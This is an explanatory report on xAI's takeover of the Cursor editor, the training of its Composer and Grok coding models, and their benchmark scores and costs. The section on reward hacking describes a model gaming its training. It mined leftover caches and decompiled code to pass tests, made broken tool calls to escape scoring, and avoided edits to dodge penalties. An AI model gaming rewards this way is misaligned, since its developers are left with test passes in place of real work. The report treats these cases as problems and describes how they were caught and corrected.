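The desktop app got a new Agents Window, the screen where a programmer starts and supervises agents. Cursor had introduced the window on April 2 with version 3 of its editor. VibeCodeHQ's *Cursor 3 Ships a New Interface Built From Scratch* (2026) describes it as making agent management central and file editing secondary. The November version no longer depends on the internals of VS Code, the Microsoft editor that Cursor had modified. VS Code was designed for a person editing files, so it was probably an awkward base for a screen that xAI says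 can run dozens or even hundreds of agents at once.

xAI announced on X that it had rewritten the product from scratch, and that it was now three to ten times as fast and used less memory. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the more detailed claims in the official announcement. The window responds three times as fast as before, and switching between long conversations, which used to take several seconds, is almost instant. These are the company's own measurements. The detailed claims are about the Agents Window, which suggests that the rewrite covered that window and not the whole editor.

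The company also said that a small team of engineers, product managers and designers used Grok Build's own agents to do the rewrite in a few weeks, instead of the several months they had expected. Outsiders can't check how realistic that estimate was, but the rewrite did mean that xAI's engineers were using their own agent on a large project. Internal use of the agent had been a problem at the start of the year.

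### Why Cursor's harness replaced xAI's

xAI's own harness had powered the terminal tool for 200 days. The most natural explanation for replacing it is that Cursor's was better. Cursor had been improving its agent since 2024 with complaints from a very large number of programmers, while xAI had started in May with a few subscribers. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credits the harness with making Cursor popular.

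The cost of maintaining two harnesses may have been as important as their quality. A company with two has to fix many bugs twice and adapt each new model to both. Cursor's harness also already supported models from several suppliers, a feature xAI now wanted in its terminal tool. Dropping xAI's harness could have made sense for SpaceX even if the two had been equally good.

Milich and Ginsberg had come from Cursor in March to lead product work, but within nine months xAI was using Cursor's harness, which it got through the purchase. This suggests that two experienced managers could not quickly reproduce what a whole company had learned from its users. The terminal tool did keep its interface, which they may have helped to design, so their work was not necessarily a failure.

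The replacement also makes the code xAI published in July less useful as a safeguard, because that code is for the old harness. Programmers who inspected that code for hidden uploads would need to inspect the new harness as well, if xAI publishes it.

### A neutral tool with a supplier's name

*The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that developers had chosen Cursor partly because it didn't seem to favor any one company's model. Grok is also the name of one of those models. The new name does not change how the software works, and the terminal menu offered more choices after November 30 than before. But the name may matter to a manager who has to explain to a client why the company's code is passing through a product called Grok.

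The prices are a better reason to doubt the tool's neutrality. Under the new plans, programmers pay for each request to Claude, while requests to Grok draw on an allowance included in the plan. Many people will try the included model first, so SpaceX can favour its own models without removing anyone else's. Programmers who prefer Claude might find it simpler to pay Anthropic for Claude Code.

Access to outside models also depends on their makers. On December 1, Cornelißen found OpenAI's models missing from the editor's published list, while AlternativeTo reported that they were still available for the time being. The agreement announced the next day settled the question, but until then a team deciding whether to renew could not have known which models it would get.

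The editor has a privacy mode, on by default for teams, in which xAI promises not to train on customers' code. Even in this mode, the agent sends code to the company whose models the customer chooses. The July uploads came from the terminal tool and did not involve Cursor's users, but their editor now has the same name and owner as that tool. Cornelißen advises teams to check that privacy mode is on and to find out which company their contract is with.

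Programmers also benefited, since the editor they knew still worked and they could also use Cursor's harness in the terminal. In August, Cursor had promised that SpaceX's computers would let it offer "more capable models at lower cost". For people happy with Grok, the October plans partly fulfilled that promise.

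## How the coding models were trained with Cursor

Cursor has given far more detail about how it trains its Composer coding models than xAI has about how it trains Grok. The two companies have built Grok models together since the spring of 2026, so the Composer reports are the best guide to how those models were probably made.

### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Training starts with a base model, which learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text and code. Cursor skipped this stage for Composer 2, its March 2026 model, and built on an existing open model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor compared candidates on their knowledge of programming, their ability to track a program's state and how well they predicted Cursor's own code. It chose Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, the numbers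 that training adjusts, but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model store a lot of knowledge while limiting the computation needed for each answer.

In the second stage, Cursor trained the model further on predicting text, this time mostly code. It used passages of 32,000 tokens for most of this stage, then passages of up to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle long sessions. The stage ended with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples of coding tasks.

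Cursor's researchers also tested whether the extra training on code helped. They gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder, three different amounts of it, then put each version through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after the extra training earned higher rewards at the end. Three versions of one small model are limited evidence, but the result fits the complaint from xAI's staff in March that poor data was holding Grok back.

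In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model works as an agent on a copy of a software project, and Cursor scores the result. Each attempt takes place in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the others, and Cursor can run hundreds of thousands of these at once. The model trains with the same harness that customers use, and Cursor runs a second copy of its product's servers so that tools such as code search work as they do for customers.

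### Eight attempts at one task

Cursor uses tasks like this invented example. An agent deletes the discount-code feature from an online shop's software and leaves the rest working. The model in training then has to write the feature again. It makes eight separate attempts, and three pass the tests for that feature.

If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average for the group is 3/8, or 0.375. Each successful attempt is 0.625 above the average and each failed one is 0.375 below it. Training makes the choices in the three successful attempts more likely and the choices in the other five less likely, in proportion to those differences. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, but it must sometimes find one. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. The same is true if all eight pass, so developers need harder tasks as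 a model improves.

A common version of this method also divides each difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores vary. Cursor leaves that step out. When scores are very close together, the division magnifies tiny differences. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but one loses a hundredth of a point for clumsy style. With the division, training would push the model away from that correct attempt more than three times as hard as from a failed attempt in the discount example.

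Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. For example, a model that restores the discount feature in three of eight attempts might do so in seven after training. Cursor therefore also measured how often at least one of several attempts succeeded. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, the company's summary of the work, reports that both this figure and the average rose during training, which suggests that the model was also learning to solve problems it previously couldn't solve.

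When Composer fills its context window on a long job, it summarises its progress and continues from the summary. In training, the score for the finished job applies to the summaries as well as the code. Leaving an important instruction out of a summary tends to make the job fail, so training makes such omissions less common.

Cursor also deducts points for effort, to discourage the model from spending too long on simple tasks such as fixing a spelling mistake. The deduction is C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)), where x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. Cursor has not published its values for k and q. If k = 1 and q = 0.5, chosen here to keep the arithmetic easy, the formula becomes 2(√(1 + x) − 1). The model then loses 2 points for the first 3 units of effort, another 2 for the next 5, and 2 more for the 7 after that. Extra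 work therefore loses more points on an easy task than on one that is already long.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives two examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as its developers intended. Both happened while Cursor was training Composer 2.5, which it released in May. In one task, the model found a leftover cache from a tool that checks Python code, worked out the file's format, and recovered a deleted function's signature, meaning its name and inputs. In another, it turned compiled Java code back into readable code to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface.

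In the discount example, the model might find a compiled copy of the old feature and rebuild the feature from that. The tests would pass, and training would make the model more likely to search for leftover code next time, even though there is no old copy to find when a customer wants a new feature.

Cursor caught both cases with AI agents that monitor the training attempts. It has not described how it fixed them, although deleting leftover files before each attempt would be an obvious precaution. It also filters the virtual machines' internet access, which makes it harder for a model to look up the original project. Developers can also hide some tests from the model, or have a second model read the solution and judge whether it does what the task required.

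Other bad habits affect code quality without breaking any test. Cursor noticed that Composer 2 had started to leave long reasoning in code comments and sometimes stopped using any tool except the terminal. The team added further rewards and penalties to correct this. Each correction depends on somebody noticing the problem, and Cursor acknowledges that larger training runs need more care.

### Composer and the Kimi disclosure

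Cursor released the first Composer in late 2025 and, as Willison notes, advertised it as four times faster than models of similar intelligence. Version 1.5 came next. Cursor then launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi.

A developer called Fynn discovered the connection from an internal name in Cursor's API responses. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission and promised to be clearer about the origin of future models. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and confirmed that Cursor was using Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

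Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing that went into Composer 2. On CursorBench, a benchmark that Cursor builds from its engineers' real sessions, the company's own training raised the score from 36 for Kimi to 61.3 for Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, Composer 2 scored 73.7%, barely above the 73% that Moonshot reported for Kimi. Cursor had measured only 65.1% for Kimi in its own harness, so part of the gain may have come from fitting the model to Cursor's tools, which is still useful to people who work in Cursor.

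Composer reduced Cursor's dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI, but Cursor still needed another company to build and openly release a good base model. Cursor used Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, and this time it named the base model in the launch post.

The improvements in Composer 2.5 came from the training that followed. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks, such as feature deletion, as it had for Composer 2, and introduced written feedback. A coding session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single score for the whole session gives little information about any one step. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, gets an error and then finishes the job, the mistake hardly affects its score.

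To train on written feedback, the developers insert a hint, such as a list of the available tools, just before the model's mistake. They then compare the model's probabilities for that step with and without the hint. If the model would choose the missing tool 30% of the time without the hint and 1% of the time with it, training moves the 30% towards 1%, for that step only. After enough examples, the model behaves as if it had been given the hint. This is a form of distillation in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has the hint, so it doesn't require a rival's outputs.

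Cursor has not disclosed the data it used for the additional pretraining and the fine-tuning of Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### What records of editing sessions add

Records of editing sessions show how programmers react to an agent's work, which a lab cannot learn from published code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is easy to simulate a computer for training but much harder to simulate the person using it.

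Their team at Cursor trains Composer with rewards based on how real users respond to it. The team gives users a version of the model and records whether they keep its edits and send dissatisfied replies. After collecting billions of tokens of this activity, the team adjusts the model, tests it for new faults and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because it means the feedback comes from almost exactly the same model that the team is adjusting.

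Cursor tested this on Composer 1.5 by comparing the adjusted model with the earlier one. Users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest and Cursor measured them itself, but it can repeat the process several times a day.

Training on real users also has loopholes. At first Cursor discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts those examples as failures. Later, the model started asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Its editing rate fell sharply until the team changed the reward.

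Cursor and xAI used far more session records to train Grok 4.5. They trained the model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including interactions between programmers and agents, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Neither company has published a comparison of the model with and without the records, so it is unclear how much the records helped.

Cursor's promise not to train on code from customers in privacy mode limits what the companies can use, although Cursor may still store some of that code to provide features. If it kept the promise, the code in the training data came from people who had the mode off. Teams have it on by default, so the records probably cover individual programmers and small projects better than the large private codebases of the most valuable customers.

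Musk announced in May that a lot of Cursor data had gone into xAI's new model. Cursor was still an independent company then, and its users had given their data to its code editor, not to xAI. The launch posts for Grok 4.5 do not explain whose data the companies used or which terms allowed Cursor to share it with xAI.

### Colossus and its tenants

xAI's main contribution was computing power. In April, Business Insider reported that Cursor would train Composer 2.5 on tens of thousands of GPUs in xAI's data centre in Memphis, according to Doolpa's *xAI to Supply Tens of Thousands of GPUs to Cursor* (2026). When Cursor released that model, it announced that it was also training a much larger one from scratch with xAI, using ten times as much computing in total. It described Colossus 2, xAI's newer cluster, as equivalent to a million H100s. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that the industry uses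 as a unit of computing power.

The original Colossus is considerably smaller. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that it is equivalent to 276,000 H100s. Anthropic announced in May that it would rent all of Colossus 1, in a post quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that xAI would continue to work on Colossus 2.

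Google signed a similar agreement a few weeks later. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) gives the price as $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029. Fortune (2026) calculates that the two contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

The original Colossus was not very useful to xAI, which helps explain why a lab trying to catch up would rent its computers to the companies ahead of it. Saleem, of the technology site Wccftech, points to its mixture of chips and to how little computing xAI was using. In a large training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results after every step, so the faster ones wait for the slowest. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among different chips, because a small group of them can handle each request alone. xAI had far fewer users to serve than Anthropic,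 which said it would use the new capacity for Claude's subscribers.

Fortune puts Anthropic's share at roughly 325,000 GPUs and Google's at about 110,000. Anthropic is therefore paying around $3,800 a month per chip, while Google will pay around $8,400, probably because it is renting newer chips. Anthropic's announcement mentioned just over 220,000 GPUs in the original Colossus, so the other 100,000 or so are presumably in Colossus 2, which its contract also covers.

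SpaceX is renting out many computers that xAI had little use for, but also some that xAI could use. Axios reported in July that xAI had trained Grok 4.5 on the same capacity it was leasing to others, and might have to choose between training and leasing as its needs grew. Anthropic's contract has a 90-day notice period, so SpaceX could take that capacity back fairly quickly. The Next Web reports that Google called its rental "bridge capacity", which suggests that Google does not expect to need the chips permanently. There is no public evidence that the rentals have delayed a Grok model, and Musk has given other reasons for the delays.

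### Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

On May 25, Musk announced that xAI had finished training V9-Medium, a base model with 1.5 trillion parameters. According to AIxploria's *Grok V9-Medium*, the model was three times the size of the one Grok was using at the time. xAI then added the Cursor data in what Musk called "supplementary training", which corresponds to the second stage of Cursor's method. Musk aimed for a release in mid-June.

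Grok 4.5 came out on July 8. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* describes the same sequence, a new base model followed by trillions of tokens of Cursor data, so V9-Medium was almost certainly the base for Grok 4.5. xAI had announced its partnership with Cursor less than five weeks before Musk said the base was finished, so it had probably begun pretraining before the announcement. In that case, Cursor's influence on the model would have come mainly from the later stages of training.

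The companies' figures for computing power are hard to reconcile. In June, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, described a 1.5-trillion-parameter model pretrained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Machine Heart's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition*. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) mentions only "tens of thousands" of GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip. The two figures may refer to different stages of training.

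xAI had also worked on its data. It removed duplicates, scored the quality of what remained and selected material by subject. The reinforcement learning used hundreds of thousands of tasks, mainly software jobs with many steps, and both automated checks and other models graded the results. Some attempts ran for many hours while the model continued to learn from others.

Cursor contributed a way to produce difficult tasks quickly. An engineer described a problem and how to check the solution, and a large group of AI agents then built and tested the environment where the model would practise. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. Many of the problems were too hard even for the leading models of the time, so Grok was less likely to learn nothing from a problem because it passed every attempt.

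The companies accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's codebase in the training data. CursorBench draws on that codebase, so Grok 4.5 had an unfair advantage on the benchmark, and Cursor left the result out of its launch post. Cursor said it could not tell how large the effect was and that it had removed the code from the data for later models.

Handy AI's *Model Drop* concluded at the time that the Composer line was dead. Cursor said it would keep Composer as a faster, cheaper model for everyday coding and promised a new version.

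Grok 4.6 followed on August 12, two days before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) says the longer supplementary training also used selected text written by AI models. xAI credited this training for part of the model's gains. It then had Grok 4.5 produce new versions of the worked examples for fine-tuning, and used other model-based checks to remove faulty ones. Reinforcement learning covered general programming and specialised work such as web development, computer-aided design and speeding up GPU code.

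xAI produced these examples with Grok, so it did not have to depend on Claude's outputs. However, Grok 4.6 could learn any of its predecessor's errors that the checks missed. xAI did not name the model that wrote the text for the supplementary training.

For Grok 4.7, released on September 21, the companies started from a new, larger base model. Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7* confirms that they trained it jointly. They again ran reinforcement learning for longer, with more weight on problems that take many hours. xAI also trained the model to use the harness of Grok Bot, its assistant for everyday tasks, according to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). Neither company's account gives the size of the new base model or describes its training data.

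Musk had promised Grok 4.7 for September 12, but xAI released it nine days late. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a possible reason for the delay: the penalty for long answers during reinforcement learning may have been too heavy, so the model gave up on hard tasks too early and did not check its work properly. Cursor had designed its curved penalty for Composer 2 to avoid this problem. xAI has not published the penalty it used for Grok, but it advertised the released model as working longer on difficult tasks and checking its work more carefully, so it had presumably corrected at least part of the fault.

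### Grok 4.8 and Grok 5

xAI had still not made Grok 4.8 generally available by December 6. Musk said in September that the model would have 2.5 trillion parameters and would finish base training that week, followed by reinforcement learning. He did not announce that reinforcement learning had begun until November 10, eight weeks later.

He attributed part of the delay to a rewrite of xAI's software. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that the lab had replaced JAX and SGLang, two widely used software packages for training and running models, with its own systems in C and C++. It had also extensively changed the examples for fine-tuning. Custom software could make later training runs faster, but xAI had to get it working first. Musk said the model's test scores were improving but the model did not yet impress him.

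xAI planned to give some Grok Bot users access in mid-November and then spend another week or two improving the model. At the end of the month, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) still listed it as being in beta, with no public price, benchmark results or release date. A rumour that it would come out on December 9 rests on a faint "9" in a teaser image, as Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, explains. xAI has not published an account of the training data or of Cursor's part in the work.

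Even less is known about Grok 5, for which xAI has not published a training method. Musk expects it to surpass Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's leading models. AIxploria, a minor website, described it in the early summer as a separate model with 6 trillion parameters, but the model was still in development.

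## Whether Grok caught up: test scores, cost and use

At Musk's deadline of June 30, 2026, xAI's newest public model was still Grok 4.3, from April. Grok 4.5 followed on July 8. Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on models from all the main labs, and its *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) puts Grok 4.5 16 points above Grok 4.3, which scored 38 on the company's Intelligence Index. Handy AI lists the leaders' scores that week as 55 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 56 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 60 for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model. If "catch up" meant having the best test scores, xAI missed the target by a long way, since it had only released Grok 4.3 by the deadline.

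### July: level with Codex

The Intelligence Index covers office work, science and general knowledge as well as programming. Artificial Analysis has a second index for coding agents, which runs each model inside a harness, as programmers would. In July this index combined three benchmarks: DeepSWE (software engineering tasks), Terminal-Bench (jobs that an agent completes by typing commands) and SWE-Atlas QnA (technical questions about code).

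Grok 4.5 scored 76 in Grok Build, which put it third, level with GPT-5.5 in Codex and just below Fable 5 in Claude Code. xAI had caught up with one of the two products it was chasing, a little over a week late. But OpenAI was about to replace GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6, which Axios reported it planned to release widely the next day. By July 17, Artificial Analysis (2026) had given GPT-5.6 Sol, the most expensive version, 59 points on the Intelligence Index.

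Cursor deserves part of the credit for July's result. Its own Composer 2.5, from May, already ranked third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The first Grok model that Cursor helped train ranked about the same.

Grok 4.5 looked weaker on some other tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs and additions to real software, it scored 64.7%, compared with 80.4% for Fable 5. Handy AI found that Grok 4.5's score on DeepSWE depended on who ran the test. It scored 62% on the version that each lab runs for itself, but 53% on the version with a neutral harness, where Fable 5 scored 70%. A lab knows which instructions and tools suit its own model, so its figures tend to show what the model can do under the best conditions.

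This also affects the comparisons in launch posts. Cursor said in a footnote about the SpaceXAI model that the SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench scores it printed for rival models came from the rivals themselves. Each company probably tested its own model differently.

### August and September: a brief tie

Grok came closest to the leaders in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Opus 5 and Fable 5. The day after the release, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) said Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had "muscled their way back into AI's elite ranks".

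| Artificial Analysis results | Grok | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, July | Grok 4.5: 54 | Fable 5: 60 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59 |
| Coding Agent Index, July | Grok 4.5 in Grok Build: 76 | Fable 5 in Claude Code: just above 76 | GPT-5.5 in Codex: about 76 |
| Intelligence Index, August | Grok 4.6: 61 | Opus 5: 63; Fable 5: 62 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61 |

The July and August scores are not quite on the same scale, because Artificial Analysis evidently revised its index in between. Fable 5 rose from 60 to 62 without a new version, and Artificial Analysis rates Grok 4.6 five points above Grok 4.5, although their published scores are seven points apart.

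Grok 4.6 did best in office work. In xAI's own launch figures, it looked weaker at programming than the overall index suggested. The technology site tbreak points out that it scored 65.9% on DeepSWE, against 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 26% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, against 34.6%. It had improved quickly, as Grok 4.5 scored only 15.7% on that version of Terminal-Bench, but it was still last of the four models in xAI's table, according to gmagazine, a minor website.

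The table below shows percentage scores that companies published or promoted for their own and their rivals' models, except for Fable 5's DeepSWE score, which comes from Handy AI's July comparison.

| Test | Grok | Claude | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, July | Grok 4.5: 83.3 | Fable 5: 84.3 | GPT-5.5: 83.4 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, August | Grok 4.6: 65.9 | Fable 5: 70 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73 |
| CursorBench 3.2, August | Grok 4.6: 69.9 | Fable 5: 70.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 67.2 |
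| DeepSWE 1.1, September | Grok 4.7: 71.0 | Fable 5.1: 70.0 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 72.7 |
| CursorBench 4.0, September | Grok 4.7: 46.3 | Fable 5.1: 51.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 41.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, September | Grok 4.7: 38.0 | Fable 5.1: 57.9 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 37.3 |

Terminal-Bench comes from the Laude Institute, which has made it harder several times. On version 2.1, Artificial Analysis measured 88.4% for Grok 4.6, about the same as the leading models. xAI reported 26% for the same model on version 3.0 and 20.3% on version 4.0. When several models score near the maximum, it is hard to tell from small differences which is better. Gaps between models appeared on the harder versions, which involve jobs that would take hours. People buy coding agents for such jobs, so those results are the better guide to whether xAI had caught up at coding.

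CursorBench is Cursor's own test, and Cursor helps to train Grok. On August 21, Musk announced that Grok 4.6 had taken first place on version 3.2 at its highest effort setting, which lets the model reason for longer. The post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) gives it 70.8%, against 70.5% for Fable 5 and 70.0% for Opus 5. A lead of 0.3 points on a test that belongs to one of the competitors is weak evidence that Grok is better. Still, Cursor does not seem to have designed the test to favor Grok. On the next version, which has longer tasks, Cursor and xAI published a result in which Anthropic's model beat theirs by more than five points.

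In September, xAI nearly doubled its Terminal-Bench 4.0 score with Grok 4.7 and drew level with GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok scored 38.0% according to xAI's announcement and 37.6% according to Cursor's page for the same SpaceXAI model, while Sol scored 37.3%. These differences are too small to rank the two models, because the current version of the benchmark has 66 tasks, making each worth about 1.5 points. Fable 5.1 was about 20 points ahead of both.

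By then GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's best model. On September 9, twelve days before Grok 4.7 came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had tied with Fable 5.1 for first place on both of its main indexes. Grok's tie with OpenAI's top model had lasted four weeks. xAI left Astra out of the coding rows of its table but included it in a chart for GDPval, a test of professional office work, where Grok 4.7 scored higher.

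### December, and Musk's own comparisons

Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of its tests with harder ones. Its *Grok 4.6* gives that model 31 points on the current index, about half its August score, though the model itself did not get worse. But the median for models in its price range is 43, so it went from close to the top in August to below the median by December. Grok 4.7 has replaced it and is better, but is also more than two months old.

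Grok 4.6 still has much room to improve on current coding tests, scoring 19.8% on FrontierCode and 17.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1. In August, it scored 61.3% on an earlier version of FrontierCode, close to Fable 5's 63.6%. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, its coding index now combines the two current tests with a revised SWE-Atlas from the data company Scale AI. FrontierCode has 132 software engineering tasks and comes from Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, but Artificial Analysis runs the test and averages three attempts at each task.

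Musk has usually compared Grok with Claude models that were not Anthropic's best. In July he said xAI had internally assessed Grok 4.5 as roughly level with Opus 4.7, according to a Ukrainian news report, *SpaceXAI випускає Grok 4.5, що Ілон описує як «модель класу Opus»* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic had already released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In August he predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", according to Axios. A week before its release, he ranked it only level with Opus 5.0 and below 5.1, according to a Chinese news report, *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (IT之家, 2026). He added that Grok 4.9 might match Astra or Fable, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything.

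Schock reports that in November, when asked how the unreleased Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5, Musk answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) dates the remark to November 10 and adds that Musk expected Grok 5 to pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

Musk had an incentive to praise his own product, so his admission is strong evidence that xAI had not caught up by November. He did add that Grok 4.8 had only just begun reinforcement learning and could still improve. His forecast for Grok 5 deserves less weight, because he had earlier expected to be ahead of Claude by June and then expected Grok 4.7 to beat every current model. Even if Grok 5 passes Opus 5.5 on schedule, Opus 5.5 will be several months old by then, and Anthropic may have released something better.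 Grok 4.8 still had no published benchmark results on December 6.

### The 70.8% credited to Grok Build

Some descriptions of Grok Build give its score on SWE-bench Verified as 70.8% when it came out in May 2026. xAI had published the same score for Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repairs to real software, so 70.8% means 354 successful repairs. It is much more likely that someone copied the old figure into an account of the new product than that two different models both completed 354 repairs.

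Grok Build is a harness, and its score depends on the model inside it. The tracking site Amplifying lists a model called grok-build-0.1 for xAI's tool, and Grok 4.5 as the default from July. Neither is Grok Code Fast 1. The 70.8% is therefore no evidence of progress between March and May. (Grok 4.6's 70.8% on CursorBench is a coincidence, since it comes from a different test.)

### What a task costs

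Musk was right in July that Grok was cheaper than Opus at list prices. A coding task that uses one million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $2.60 at Grok 4.6's launch prices of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. The same task would cost $8.00 at GPT-5.6 Sol's launch prices of $5 and $30.

SpaceXAI's September table shows that OpenAI had since cut Sol's price, while xAI charged the same for Grok 4.7 as for Grok 4.6.

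| Model | Price per million input / output tokens | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July | $1 / $6 | $1.60 |
| Grok 4.6 and 4.7 | $2 / $6 | $2.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, September | $4 / $20 | $6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5, August | $5 / $25 | $7.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, at launch | $5 / $30 | $8.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | $10 / $50 | $15.00 |

Even in July, OpenAI's small model, Luna, cost less than Grok 4.5. Luna scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, three points below Grok 4.5.

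A task can also cost more than the advertised prices suggest. For Grok 4.5, both prices double when a request contains more than 200,000 tokens, and the software engineer Addy Osmani warns that agents working on large codebases often reach that level. If every request in the example exceeded it, the task would cost $5.20. xAI describes the later models' prices as "starting at" $2 and $6, so the same rule may still apply. Caching lowers the cost. Grok 4.6 charges $0.50 per million cached input tokens, so if 90% of the example's input came from the cache, the task would cost $1.25.

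None of these comparisons account for the number of tokens each model needs, which varies widely. One agent may read three files and make a correct edit, while another may read thirty, try four edits and explain each one at length. In July, Artificial Analysis measured the total cost of a task on its coding index.

| Agent and model | Tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Build, Grok 4.5 | 1.9 million | $2.49 |
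| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 6.2 million | $5.07 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 7.2 million | $11.80 |

The same article also gives $2.59 for Grok. Dividing cost by tokens gives $1.31 per million tokens for Grok Build, $1.64 for Claude Code and $0.82 for Codex. Codex was cheaper per token than Grok Build, probably because more of its tokens came from the cache. Grok Build was cheaper per task because it used less than a third as many tokens as Codex, so its lower token use mattered more than its low list price, at least in this comparison.

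xAI lost some of this efficiency with later models. According to Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026), independent tests found that Grok 4.7 writes far more output than Grok 4.6, which roughly doubles its cost per task at the highest effort setting. If the example's cost doubled, it would rise from $2.60 to $5.20. This is only 13% less than the $6.00 for Sol, whereas the list prices suggest a saving of 57%. Cursor reports an average of $10.19 per task for Grok 4.7 on the latest CursorBench, where the agent takes 110 steps. Grok 4.6 had cost $2.81 on the August version, but the newer tasks are longer, so much of that increase comes from the test.

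Failed attempts also cost money, so PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) calculates the cost of a completed task by multiplying the cost of one attempt by the number of attempts a model is likely to need. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Grok 4.6 succeeded 20.3% of the time and would need about 4.9 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 37.3% of the time and would need about 2.7. Grok costs $2.60 an attempt and Sol costs $6.00, so a completed task costs about $12.80 with Grok and $16.10 with Sol. Grok is still cheaper, but by 20% per completed task instead of 57% per attempt.

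PitchBook adds that this formula makes cheap models look better than they are because it treats each attempt as independent, although failures are often related. The formula also omits the programmer's time. If a programmer who earns $60 an hour spends five minutes discovering that an edit is wrong, that time costs $5, more than the $3.40 that Grok saves on one attempt.

At the end of June, xAI could not claim equal quality at a lower price, because Grok 4.3 was too far behind. From July 8 it could, because an independent tester found that Grok 4.5 matched Codex on the coding index at half the cost. In August, Grok 4.6 kept the advantage over OpenAI's Sol on the general index, although it was weaker at coding. By the autumn the claim was harder to defend. Grok 4.7 was roughly as good as Sol at coding, but OpenAI had lowered Sol's price and Grok had begun to use more tokens. OpenAI had also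 become cheaper at the top of the market, where Artificial Analysis found in September that OpenAI's Astra matched Fable 5.1 on the coding index at about 60% of the cost. Grok remained much cheaper than Anthropic's best model, but it was not as good.

### How much developers use it

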